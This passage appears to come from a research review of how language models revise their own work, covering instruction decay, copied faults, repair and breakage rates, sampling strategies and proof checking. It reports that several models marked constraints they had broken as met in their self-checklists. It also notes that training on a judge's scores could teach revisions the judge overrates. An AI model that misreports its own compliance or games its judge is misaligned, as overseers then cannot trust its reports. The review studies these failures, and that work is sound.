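Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. In the experiment, a model investigating a software failure reads a policy document at the second turn. Three of the document's eight rules require something, such as including an incident number in every response, and the other five forbid something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After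 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a full incident report, and a program checks it against all eight rules.

Some conversations also included 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. These are the results for Mistral Large 3, with 30 trials for each figure. The first two columns of percentages come from conversations without the tool descriptions:

| Turn of the report | Included the incident number | Avoided bullet points | Avoided bullet points, with tool descriptions |
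|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 53% |
| 13 | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 43% |
| 20 | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The contrast between the two rules is large, but most of the evidence for a general difference comes from the ban on bullet points. At turn 25, without the tool descriptions, Mistral still avoided headings in 87% of reports, the first person in 97% and "however" in all of them. Only compliance with the ban on code blocks fell similarly, to 53%. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points as conversations grew longer, but it ended fewer than half of its reports with the required audit tag at every length. Gemma 4 31B obeyed every rule in every trial without the tool descriptions.

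Kruthof's results also suggest that models are not generally worse at following prohibitions than other constraints. Models broke 2.5% of the prohibitions in the research briefs, the lowest rate for any type of constraint, compared with 19.8% of the limits on resources. They may break a ban on bullet points more often than other prohibitions because they tend to use bullet points in long reports.

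Gamage attributes the decay to the growing amount of text, which would leave less of the model's attention for the policy document. To test the effect of length, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral ones that were at least as long. The neutral text produced 38% of the original descriptions' increase in failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length in both models. However, Gamage tracked the decay of individual rules in other models, so this control doesn't show what caused that decay. In Mistral, the extra 10,000 tokens made no consistent difference after turn 5.

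Imitation is another possible explanation. A model that breaks a rule by using bullet points at turn 10 may copy that format at turn 16. It may also copy the required incident number from its earlier answers, and so keep following that rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate imitation from the effect of length, and suggests repeating it with earlier violations removed from the history.

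### Instructions that a model remembers but does not apply

Models do not seem to break instructions in long conversations mainly because they lose track of them. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models conversations that each set one lasting constraint, such as a format or a word limit, and tested it 3 to 12 turns later. When an answer broke the constraint, they asked the model to state it in a copy of the conversation. The model could do so in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%).

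This figure may include some answers that obeyed the constraint, because an answer also failed if it didn't complete the current request. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, but without it the share was still 84.4%.

Average success hardly changed as conversations grew longer, from 90.9% after 3 turns to 90.0% after 12. DeepSeek-v4-Flash made no mistakes. In another test, of the six models other than Gemini, success on numerical, format and logical rules was 94.4% at 12 turns, 95.8% at 30 and 90.3% at 50. At 50 turns, the models could state every numerical constraint but met only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the answer. A model can also miscount the words in its first reply, so these failures are weak evidence of a memory problem.

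Kruthof's experiment is closer to revision because the models kept working on the same document. Seven models wrote proposals for 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints and several prohibited approaches. Over six turns, the user asked for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding another component. In a comparison group, the user only wrote "Continue."

The models could state the constraints almost perfectly, but their proposals still departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of a model's final proposals departed from a constraint the model could state. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus rated most of these departures as slight. Human raters found a clear violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

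The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so a lack of space can't explain the decline in constraint following. The number of turns doesn't explain most of it either. Proposals scored about 0.33 points lower on a four-point scale for following constraints after six turns of requested improvements than after six turns of "Continue." A request to add a component can conflict with a budget, and the models usually followed the latest request without mentioning the conflict.

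The models' own checks rarely helped. Kruthof's prompts asked for a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Five commercial models listed 229 constraints that the judge considered broken, but marked 223 of them as met and none as broken. The models failed to find these faults even though the context was fairly short, the instructions were available, and they could recite them.

Asking the models to restate the brief after the second and fourth turns helped some of them. The share of proposals that broke a constraint the model remembered fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama.

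### Instructions that the user has withdrawn

Repeating old instructions can do harm if the user has since changed them. Zhu and Yuan tested a system that repeats a list of constraints before each answer. When the list was out of date, models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the list reduced the rate to zero.

Models can also keep following a withdrawn instruction without any reminder of it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, gave models programming tasks and required them to include extra, empty functions. The user then withdrew the requirement for one of them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases with two such requirements, 23.8% with five, and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 trials each.

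The problem appeared as soon as the user withdrew the requirement and didn't grow over the next few turns. The number of requirements therefore mattered much more than the length of the conversation, at least over the eight turns Zhu tested. The conversations contained only the user's messages, with none of the model's earlier programs. In a real revision, earlier drafts would also contain the withdrawn function, which could make it harder to remove.

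Zhu's most effective remedy replaced the conversation with a single list of the requirements still in force. None of the checkable programs Qwen3-8B then wrote included the withdrawn function, but more of its output was malformed, up to about 10% in some conditions. A one-sentence note that the requirement no longer applied was less disruptive and reduced the rate at which the withdrawn function appeared from 13.5% to 8.7%.

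### Faults copied from earlier drafts

An earlier draft can mislead a model even when the instructions are clear. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, compared how well 11 models solved problems from scratch and after reading a wrong solution. They told the models to check the solution before writing their own. They also chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, since revision has the most to offer there. These are some of the results:

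| Task | Model | From scratch | After one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics | GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| Game of 24 | GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| Game of 24 | Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% |

The AIME comparison used only 13 problems, so the small declines for GPT-5 and Gemini are uncertain. On other mathematics sets, a wrong solution sometimes made no difference to these two models. The Game of 24 results come from 653 puzzles and also show how the wrong solution influenced the models. Each puzzle gives four numbers to combine into 24 by arithmetic, so a solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted how many changes it takes to turn one tree into another. By this measure, the solutions that models wrote after reading a wrong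 one were closer to it than solutions written from scratch.

Even when told that the solution was wrong, most models did worse than they had from scratch, and their Game of 24 solutions still resembled the wrong one. GPT-OSS-20B also did worse on its next attempt after concluding on its own that a solution was wrong. When it repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of majority voting over separate answers rose.

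A single wrong solution is short, so these losses come from the context's content rather than its length. They also suggest that faults persist between drafts, contrary to the assumption of independence. Removing the faulty parts recovered most of the loss on difficult science questions, where GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% from scratch, 16.9% after reading a wrong solution, and 43.7% when it first filtered that solution to keep only the useful steps.

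### Features lost while building a website

Revising a long program combines several of these problems. In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had models build websites over ten turns, with each request adding or changing a feature. An automated agent then used the finished site and checked it against test cases. They defined the forgetting rate as the share of tests passed in earlier turns that the final version fails. If features from the first nine turns passed 30 tests when the model wrote them, and 24 of those tests still pass at the end, the rate is 20%.

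They also gave each model all the requests at once and measured how many tests the resulting site passed:

| Model | Tests passed, all requests at once | Tests passed, ten turns | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 56.0% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | 75.0% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did clearly worse when it worked in stages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better over ten turns than with a single long request. The benefit of breaking a task into steps can therefore outweigh the harm from a growing history.

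To test the effect of length, Wu and colleagues shortened the history by limiting how much Claude Sonnet 4 could write at each turn. On 12 of the websites, reducing the limit from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised the pass rate from 42.0% to 47.8%. The pass rate was 76.1% when the model received all the requests at once, so the shorter history closed about a sixth of the gap. This may understate the benefit, because the stricter limit cut off 88% of the model's outputs. The history can also still be long, since ten outputs can total 100,000 tokens.

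Models usually lost a feature when a later request changed the same part of the site. For example, a model asked to add a second button might replace the first one. Repeating all earlier instructions at each turn reduced GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. Having the model test the site against every past instruction, then rewrite it using the results, reduced the rate to 0.4%. Testing only the latest instruction left it at 16.1%. A model that revises its own work should therefore check every requirement after each rewrite, including those the previous draft met.

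### What survives a long conversation

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules, followed by up to 200 turns of distracting text. Each turn added 400 to 800 words, and some of this text contradicted the original facts. The models retained the key facts and instructions far better than the researchers had expected.

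In this test, however, the model's own recent answers could repeat the facts and help it remember them, because at each turn it had to summarize the conversation or answer a question that depended on those facts. A model revising a report doesn't usually restate its instructions in every draft, which is a reason to keep a short, current list of requirements next to the latest draft.

In another of Ma and Liu's tests, the models broke simple instructions even with no history. GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay, unless a further instruction asked for detail. A model that breaks a constraint in its fourth draft might also have broken it in the first, so a study of revision needs to measure compliance in both drafts.

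### Whether a long history causes failed revision

Models sometimes follow instructions less well after long histories. The 50-turn conversations provide the clearest evidence, and repeating instructions often helps. But longer conversations also contain more of the model's own mistakes and, in some studies, more constraints or requests that conflict with earlier ones. In the attempts to isolate length, which covered only three models, length explained between none and 38% of one effect and about a sixth of another.

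None of the four failures requires a long context. With over 90% of the context window empty, Kruthof's models broke constraints they could recite. Zhu's small model followed withdrawn instructions immediately, and a single wrong solution misled many of the models Cheng and colleagues tested. Poor long-context instruction following may make each problem worse, but calling them all forgetting would suggest the wrong remedy.

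Most of these studies also test conversations, in which each turn brings a new question or demand. Canaverde and colleagues deliberately gave no feedback and allowed no revision. In self-refinement, the request usually stays the same and the model revises one answer, so its latest draft already meets many of the constraints. That draft could help the model keep meeting them, just as earlier incident numbers seem to have helped Mistral include the next one, but it could also lead the model to repeat the draft's faults.

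Guided refinement succeeded in RefineBench and in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which shows that models can handle several rounds of revision. In these tests, each list of faults appears right next to the rewrite, so the broken constraints are easier to locate. But the model still has to preserve the constraints that aren't on the list.

When a model revises a short text for only a few rounds, poor self-criticism is the better-supported explanation for failure. In long documents with many constraints, an effect of history length is plausible but unmeasured. It probably varies widely between models, because some lost almost nothing in these tests while others failed most of the time.

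### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would keep the feedback the same and vary only the history. Researchers could collect long drafts written under thirty constraints that a program can check. For each draft, the program would list every broken constraint, and the model would make one revision using that list. The same draft, instructions and list would appear in all five conditions:

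| Context for the revision | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Instructions, latest draft and list of faults | The success rate with almost no history |
| The same, plus all earlier drafts and comments | Whether the real history does harm |
| The same, plus unrelated text of equal length | Whether length alone does harm |
| The same, plus earlier drafts with their faults corrected | Whether copied faults explain the harm |
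| The full history, with the current instructions repeated at the end | Whether a reminder removes the harm |

The researchers would count the listed faults the model repaired separately from the other constraints it broke. In a copy of each conversation, they would also ask the model to state its instructions. In some trials, the user would withdraw a constraint before the revision, to test whether a longer history makes the old instruction harder for the model to drop.

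To compare the effect of history with that of self-criticism, they would then repeat the shortest condition with the model's own comments in place of the complete list. If success fell sharply in this condition but stayed the same as the history grew, the main limit would be the model's ability to find faults. If success fell mainly when unrelated text was added, the main limit would be the length of the context. Pan and colleagues varied the number of earlier rounds in their essay experiment, but they studied its effect on the judge's scores and didn't hold the feedback fixed.

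Detecting small effects would require a fairly large sample. If each of ten constraints survives 96% of the time instead of 97%, the chance of keeping all ten falls from 74% to 66%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 630 independent drafts in each condition. Using the same drafts in every condition should reduce that number. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with texts from one page to forty, because a revision history that doesn't affect a water shut-off notice could still affect a long report.

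## When repeated revision improves an answer

Whether another round of revision helps depends on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right ones wrong. The model corrects fewer answers if it is poor at finding faults, and it ruins more of the right ones if it loses track of its instructions. A single calculation using these two rates can therefore account for both limits on self-refinement.

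### Repair against breakage

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision. Let f be the repair rate, the chance that one revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the breakage rate, the chance that it spoils a right one. After the round, the share of right answers is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

If f and b stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches

f / (f + b)

At that level, the model spoils as many answers as it fixes. The distance to the limit is multiplied by 1 − f − b each round, and the limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

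Suppose 70% of first drafts are right, and each revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f = 0.2 and spoils a right one with probability b. If b = 0.1, the first revision fixes 6 answers in every 100 and spoils 7, and accuracy falls towards 67% with repeated revision. If b = 0.02, the first revision still fixes 6 but spoils only 1.4, and accuracy rises towards 91%.

Revision raises accuracy only while f/b, the ratio of the repair rate to the breakage rate, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of first answers that are right. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement tightens quickly as a rises. The ratio has to be more than 3 when 75% of first answers are right, and more than 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a model that spoils more than about 5% of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

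In Zhang's counts, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers on BoolQ and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right. Olmo-3.1-32B fixed only 20.7% but spoiled 1.4%, and gained 1.7 points. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled more than 5.4% of its right ones, but it gained a lot because few of its first answers were right.

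Accuracy before and after revision shows only the net change, not how often revision repairs wrong answers or breaks right ones. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's first round of unaided revision reduced its right answers from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that this drop is consistent with anything from no repairs and 8 breakages to 9 repairs and 17 breakages. GPT-4 needed to get better at finding errors if it repaired nothing, but needed only a way to leave right answers alone if it repaired all nine wrong ones.

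### What determines the two rates

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses the repair rate as the chance of detecting a fault times the chance that the correction works, and the breakage rate as the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the resulting rewrite does damage. The system gave the model a reference value for each claim it flagged, and 80–97% of corrections then worked. The detection rate ranged from 19% to 94%, so it accounted for most of the variation in how much the process helped.

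For a text with many constraints, keeping instructions affects both rates. Suppose a draft breaks one of ten constraints. The model notices the fault 60% of the time, fixes it in 90% of those cases, and preserves each of the other nine constraints with probability 0.97. The repair rate is then

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97^9 = 0.41

If a draft meets all ten constraints, suppose the model still sees a fault 20% of the time and rewrites the draft. The breakage rate is

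0.2 × (1 − 0.97^10) = 0.053

These rates give a limit of 89%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.05 | 89% |
| The model notices 30% of faults | 0.21 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Each constraint survives with probability 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 62% |
| Thirty constraints | 0.22 | 0.12 | 65% |

Missing 50% more faults would lower only the repair rate, whereas losing constraints also raises the breakage rate. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that every faulty draft has exactly one fault. Drafts with several faults are harder to repair, so the true limits would be lower.

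### When breakage grows with the history

The limit f/(f + b) assumes that the model is no more likely to spoil an answer in the tenth round than in the first. If it loses more constraints as drafts and comments pile up, b rises. The last column of this table starts with b = 0.02 and adds 0.02 in every round, with f = 0.2 throughout:

| Round | b = 0.10 | b = 0.02 | b rises from 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
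| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 81.0% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.2% | 75.3% |
| 6 | 67.1% | 86.2% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 66.9% | 88.0% | 62.1% |

When breakage rises, accuracy peaks after three rounds and is below its starting level after six. A developer who measured only the first round would predict that accuracy would climb to 91%. The best time to stop is just before b exceeds f(1 − a)/a, so the developer must also measure b in later rounds.

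There is little evidence that context length alone raises b, but the content of the context can change b sharply. Reitich had a model revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the context also included material that another model had written to help, it broke 100, although the programs, the core instruction and the tests were the same.

### Published models of repeated revision

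Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their "confidence level" is 1 − b and their "critique score" is f. They estimated both from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured curves. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time.

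In these experiments, the model saw only its latest answer in each round, so the context did not grow. Yang and colleagues found that f and b stayed nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but this doesn't show that they would stay constant if the model saw the full history of drafts and comments.

Average rates can also mislead when questions differ. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the model never spoils them. It has a 60% chance per round of fixing each of 10 wrong answers, and no chance of fixing the other 20. In the first round f is 0.2 and b is 0, so the formula predicts 100%, but accuracy can never pass 80%.

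*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the rates for each question. Small networks, trained on the model's earlier attempts at other questions, predict the model's starting accuracy, repair rate (f) and breakage rate (b). The system revises only if the starting accuracy is below f/(f + b), with a margin for error. In tests with three models and five benchmarks, it did better than the parallel and sequential methods the researchers compared it with. The full version also uses a verifier's scores to decide when to stop, so errors in those scores can affect that decision.

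*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) also gives each problem its own rates. If f is greater than b on a problem, the limit is above 50%, and a majority vote over a long enough chain of revisions will be right even if both rates are tiny. The chain may need to be very long. With f = 0.02 and b = 0.01, accuracy approaches 67%, but the remaining gap halves only about every 23 rounds.

Published rates aren't always comparable. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports recoveries and regressions as shares of all questions, and counts them by changes in the majority answer across several parallel chains. Dividing its recovery share by the share of questions that were wrong before the round gives a repair rate as defined here.

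Zhang tested a simpler way to decide when to revise, in which a classifier predicts from the first answer whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B reached only 56.1% with the classifier, compared with 83.7% for always revising. A classifier has to predict whether the model can fix an answer, which is harder than predicting whether the answer is wrong. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

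### Parallel and sequential sampling

Revision uses computation that could instead go to best-of-N or majority voting. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that sequential revision slightly outperformed parallel sampling on competition mathematics. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of the two methods worked best on harder ones. Although they had trained their model to revise, it still turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose among the versions.

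*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Gemini 2.5, models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, parallel sampling took a majority vote over separate solutions, while sequential sampling used the last solution after up to eight rounds.

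For the same number of solutions, parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling with every model family, most clearly with Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. In the sequential runs, showing the model only its latest solution worked slightly better than showing it all its previous solutions.

The prompt "Please re-answer." also worked better than asking the model to review its previous response, find its problems and improve it. With the review prompt, accuracy sometimes fell from round to round, for example with the Qwen3 models. The model may have found faults that did not exist, which would have raised b, but the researchers did not measure the two rates. On programming problems, the two prompts worked about equally well.

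Gu and colleagues then tested three explanations for the gap, including that voting gives parallel sampling an unfair advantage. But voting over the sequential solutions didn't raise their accuracy, and the gap remained, or even grew, when a perfect verifier chose from each set. On programming problems, choosing by the number of tests passed did narrow the gap, partly because it recovered correct programs that later rounds had broken.

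Context length does not seem to explain why revision did worse than parallel sampling. A model that saw only its latest solution read just one or two thousand extra tokens and still did worse. The researchers also put irrelevant code in front of programming problems for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a single attempt, it solved 62.2% of the problems with no added code and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of it. The best of eight attempts solved 77.8% in both cases.

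This is good evidence that length did not cause the gap on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about long revisions of documents, because each problem was short, came after the irrelevant text, and had no list of constraints to track.

The best-supported explanation is that the models explored too little. After seeing earlier solutions, they reasoned for far fewer tokens and sometimes repeated a solution word for word. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave the wrong answer 147 in both the seventh and eighth rounds, with nearly the same argument. Two text-similarity models also scored solutions within a chain as more similar to one another than separate solutions were.

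A model that copies its last answer has a low f and a low b, so its accuracy barely moves, while parallel sampling keeps producing new attempts. When the researchers gave models the errors from every test, including the hidden ones, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger DeepSeek model, but not for the smaller DeepSeek model. Feedback this complete is rarely available outside an experiment.

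Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, but later rounds of revision used less reasoning. Revision would therefore look somewhat better in a comparison at equal token counts.

### Ways to change the rates

The main remedies act on different rates, and some of them need a verifier to score drafts:

| Remedy | Main effect | Does it need a score for each draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the constraints | Lowers b and raises f | No |
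| Starting again from a clean context | Raises f | No, but something must detect the bad draft |
| Keeping the old draft unless the new one scores higher | Lowers b | Yes |
| Keeping only high-scoring drafts in the context | Raises f | Yes |
| Training the model to revise | Can improve both | Only during training |

The easiest fix is to restate the constraints. In the example with ten constraints, raising the chance that each one is still met after a revision from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the limit from 89% to 96%. The list has to be current, since models often follow outdated reminders.

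Starting again helps because a wrong draft makes the next attempt more likely to repeat its mistake. If the model starts again whenever it detects a wrong draft, the chance f of correcting a wrong draft is the chance of detecting it times the chance of solving the problem from scratch. Restarting when the draft is right risks replacing it with a wrong answer, so a system should restart only when it has some evidence of a fault.

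A system can also keep the useful parts of a draft. Cheng and colleagues had models write a fresh high-level strategy, then use it to filter a wrong solution. On 21 competition problems, Nemotron-32B was right 80.4% of the time from scratch, 65.5% after reading a wrong solution, and 92.0% after filtering it. Filtering doesn't always recover the loss. On a code-reasoning test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 61.3% from scratch and 49.7% with a filtered solution. Rewriting the wrong solution gave less consistent results than filtering it, probably because the mistake influenced the rewrite. Filtering and rewriting each at least double the computation.

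### Keeping the better draft

A system can also compare each revision with the previous draft and keep whichever scores higher. *CyberCorrect* (2026) restores the previous version if the estimated severity of the error rises by more than 0.1. If the answer switches back and forth, it returns the version with the lowest error score. It stops after at most three rounds.

The comparison doesn't need to be very accurate to help. In the case with f = 0.2 and b = 0.1, accuracy falls towards 67%. If the scorer accepts 90% of the revisions that fix a wrong answer and 20% of those that spoil a right one, the effective repair rate becomes 0.18 and the effective breakage rate 0.02, so the limit rises to 90%.

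This calculation assumes that the scorer's mistakes are independent from round to round. In practice, if the scorer overrates a wrong draft, later drafts may never outscore that draft, and the system will then keep it however long it runs. Over many rounds, the rule returns the highest-scoring draft, just as best-of-N does, so it can also over-optimise the score. Using the same model as writer and scorer makes this more likely.

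### Reward-filtered revision

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to choose which earlier answers to include in the language model's context. The reward model scores each answer, and the system adds it to the context only if the score passes a threshold. At the end, the system returns the highest-scoring answer from the whole run.

Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of sources, such as different styles of solution in its training data. Each answer in the context is evidence about which source to imitate. Suppose a good source has a 10% share of the mixture and gives the right answer half the time, while a poor source has the other 90% and is right 1% of the time. These are the model's chances of a right answer:

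| Answers in the context | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| One wrong answer | 3.6% |
| One right answer | 42.5% |
| Two right answers | 49.8% |

With best-of-N, each sample has a 5.9% chance of success. Filtering can raise that chance to nearly 50%, but no higher, because the model can't do better than its best source. Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, filtering needs fewer samples than best-of-N to get close to the best possible reward. The reduction is largest when the best source is rare but easy to tell apart from the others.

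The filter depends on the assumption that any answer above the threshold is more likely to come from the best source than from any other. If the reward model gives high scores to a bad style, training on the filtered answers will make that style more common in the language model's later samples. Best-of-N with the same reward model would at least keep sampling from the original distribution.

The possible gain on right-or-wrong tasks is also smaller than the table suggests. If the reward model could reliably identify the right answer, the system could return it immediately. Filtering is useful on these tasks only if high-scoring answers that may be wrong still help the model produce right ones.

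The experiments used two small Qwen3 models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, with up to 128 answers per question. The context held at most three accepted answers. Revision with filtered drafts generally did better than both best-of-N and revision with unfiltered drafts. Its lead lasted or grew on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but the other methods gradually caught up at large budgets on GPQA, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

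On MATH-500 with 128 answers, revision with unfiltered drafts was slightly worse than best-of-N on the three easier levels and substantially better on the two hardest. The break-even condition predicts this pattern, since easy questions have more right answers that revision could make wrong and fewer wrong ones it could fix. But this method also returns the highest-scoring answer from the run, so making a right answer wrong does harm only if the system fails to choose an earlier right one.

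The threshold affected accuracy only at the extremes. Results were nearly the same at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, but 0.90 let in too many bad drafts, and 0.99 excluded so many drafts that the method became much like best-of-N. Keeping the three highest-scoring drafts, with no threshold, did worse, especially at small budgets, because all three may be wrong on a hard problem.

Filtering still did best with a different reward model that scored only whole answers, but its accuracy fell slightly at large budgets, which Yu and colleagues suspect was due to over-optimisation. Filtering therefore reduces the harm from bad drafts but makes revision depend on the reward model twice, first to select the drafts kept in the context and then to choose the final answer.

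### Training models to revise

A model may lack the skill to revise its work when prompted, and some prompts make its answers worse. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to mark and revise parts of its reasoning as it wrote. With the prompt alone, its average over ten tasks fell from 55.9% to 40.2%, and its score on the ARC science questions fell from 85.3% to 46.8%. Some of the drop may come from trouble with the unfamiliar format, because an ordinary self-refinement prompt raised the average slightly, to 57.5%.

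The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, comparing each revised answer with several answers written without revision. The model gained 1 point if the revised answer was clearly better than their average and lost 1 point if it was clearly worse. It lost half a point if there was little difference, which discouraged needless changes.

Training raised the average to 61.7%. Most of the gain came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which rose from 46.0% to 75.0%, and summarization, which rose from 31.6% to 49.9%. School mathematics stayed at 88.8%, and Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 64.7% to 57.0%. Han and colleagues also report that the same training improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 8.2% and cut its token use by 41.6%.

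Training a model to revise doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the same comparison, three of five earlier training methods lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score, and the worst brought it down to 43.7%.

Training can also raise both the repair rate and the breakage rate. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft, reuse it if it was right, and solve the problem from scratch if it was wrong, using 40,000 examples of each kind. After reading a wrong draft, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached from scratch. On AIME 2025 problems, it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. But when the draft was right, the trained model did notably worse than before. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends on how many first drafts are right.

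*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines training with a clean context. After each attempt, the system tells the model whether it succeeded, and the model writes two to five short notes on what went wrong or right. The system then discards the attempt and puts the notes before the original prompt. Training teaches the model to answer from the prompt alone as it would with the notes.

With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 73.3% on AIME 2024. When the researchers let notes accumulate without returning to a clean prompt, it scored 66.3%. That is a difference of about two of the 30 problems, but success on WebShop, an online shopping task, also fell, from 64.7% to 52.8%. Notes with more than ten points also worked less well than short ones.

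The trained model also gained more from later self-refinement. Each extra round added 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on final outcomes alone and 0.9 for one trained only on worked examples. After three rounds, the trained model reached 78.5%.

These methods need reliable scores during training, but they don't need a reward model afterward. Liu and colleagues scored each attempt by whether it succeeded at the task, and Han and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with a reference. For a forty-page report under thirty constraints, a program could check some constraints during training, but scoring the quality of the writing would still require a judge or a reward model. A model trained on that judge's scores could learn to make revisions that the judge overrates.

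## Where the limits bind in practice

A forty-page report under thirty constraints has neither an exact check nor a short context. Other kinds of work are easier in one way or both:

| Kind of work | How reliable is the check? | How much must stay in context? | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Almost perfect for the theorem as written | Little for one small theorem, a great deal for a large project | Finding a proof and stating the right theorem |
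| Software agents | Tests catch many faults and miss others | The task, the code and the results of earlier attempts | Wrong programs that pass, and poor use of feedback |
| Writing and advice | A judge, reward model or checklist, with errors that are hard to measure | Every instruction, the drafts and the comments | Unstated criteria, missed faults and lost constraints |

### Proofs checked in Lean

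A proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is a small, verified program, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. A model can therefore keep generating proofs until the checker accepts one, and returning that proof amounts to oracle selection.

An exact check also makes very long proofs possible, because a model can prove one small theorem at a time and use each one in later proofs. In 2026, Anthropic used Claude to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

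Suppose half of all attempts at those theorems were valid and Lean accepted one in a thousand invalid proofs. About 0.1% of the accepted proofs would be wrong, or roughly 30 of the 29,500. Any one of them could break the main result, so a false positive rate that is excellent for software tests would be far too high here.

The first attempts failed even with this check in place. The agents soon lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which keeps all the theorem statements in a dependency graph. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, and Anthropic credits it with reducing the effects of fading memory. Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and earlier results easier to find, so the graph may not explain the whole improvement. Still, Lean judged the proofs correctly throughout, so the agents' difficulty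 was in keeping track of the work.

### When the proof is right and the theorem is wrong

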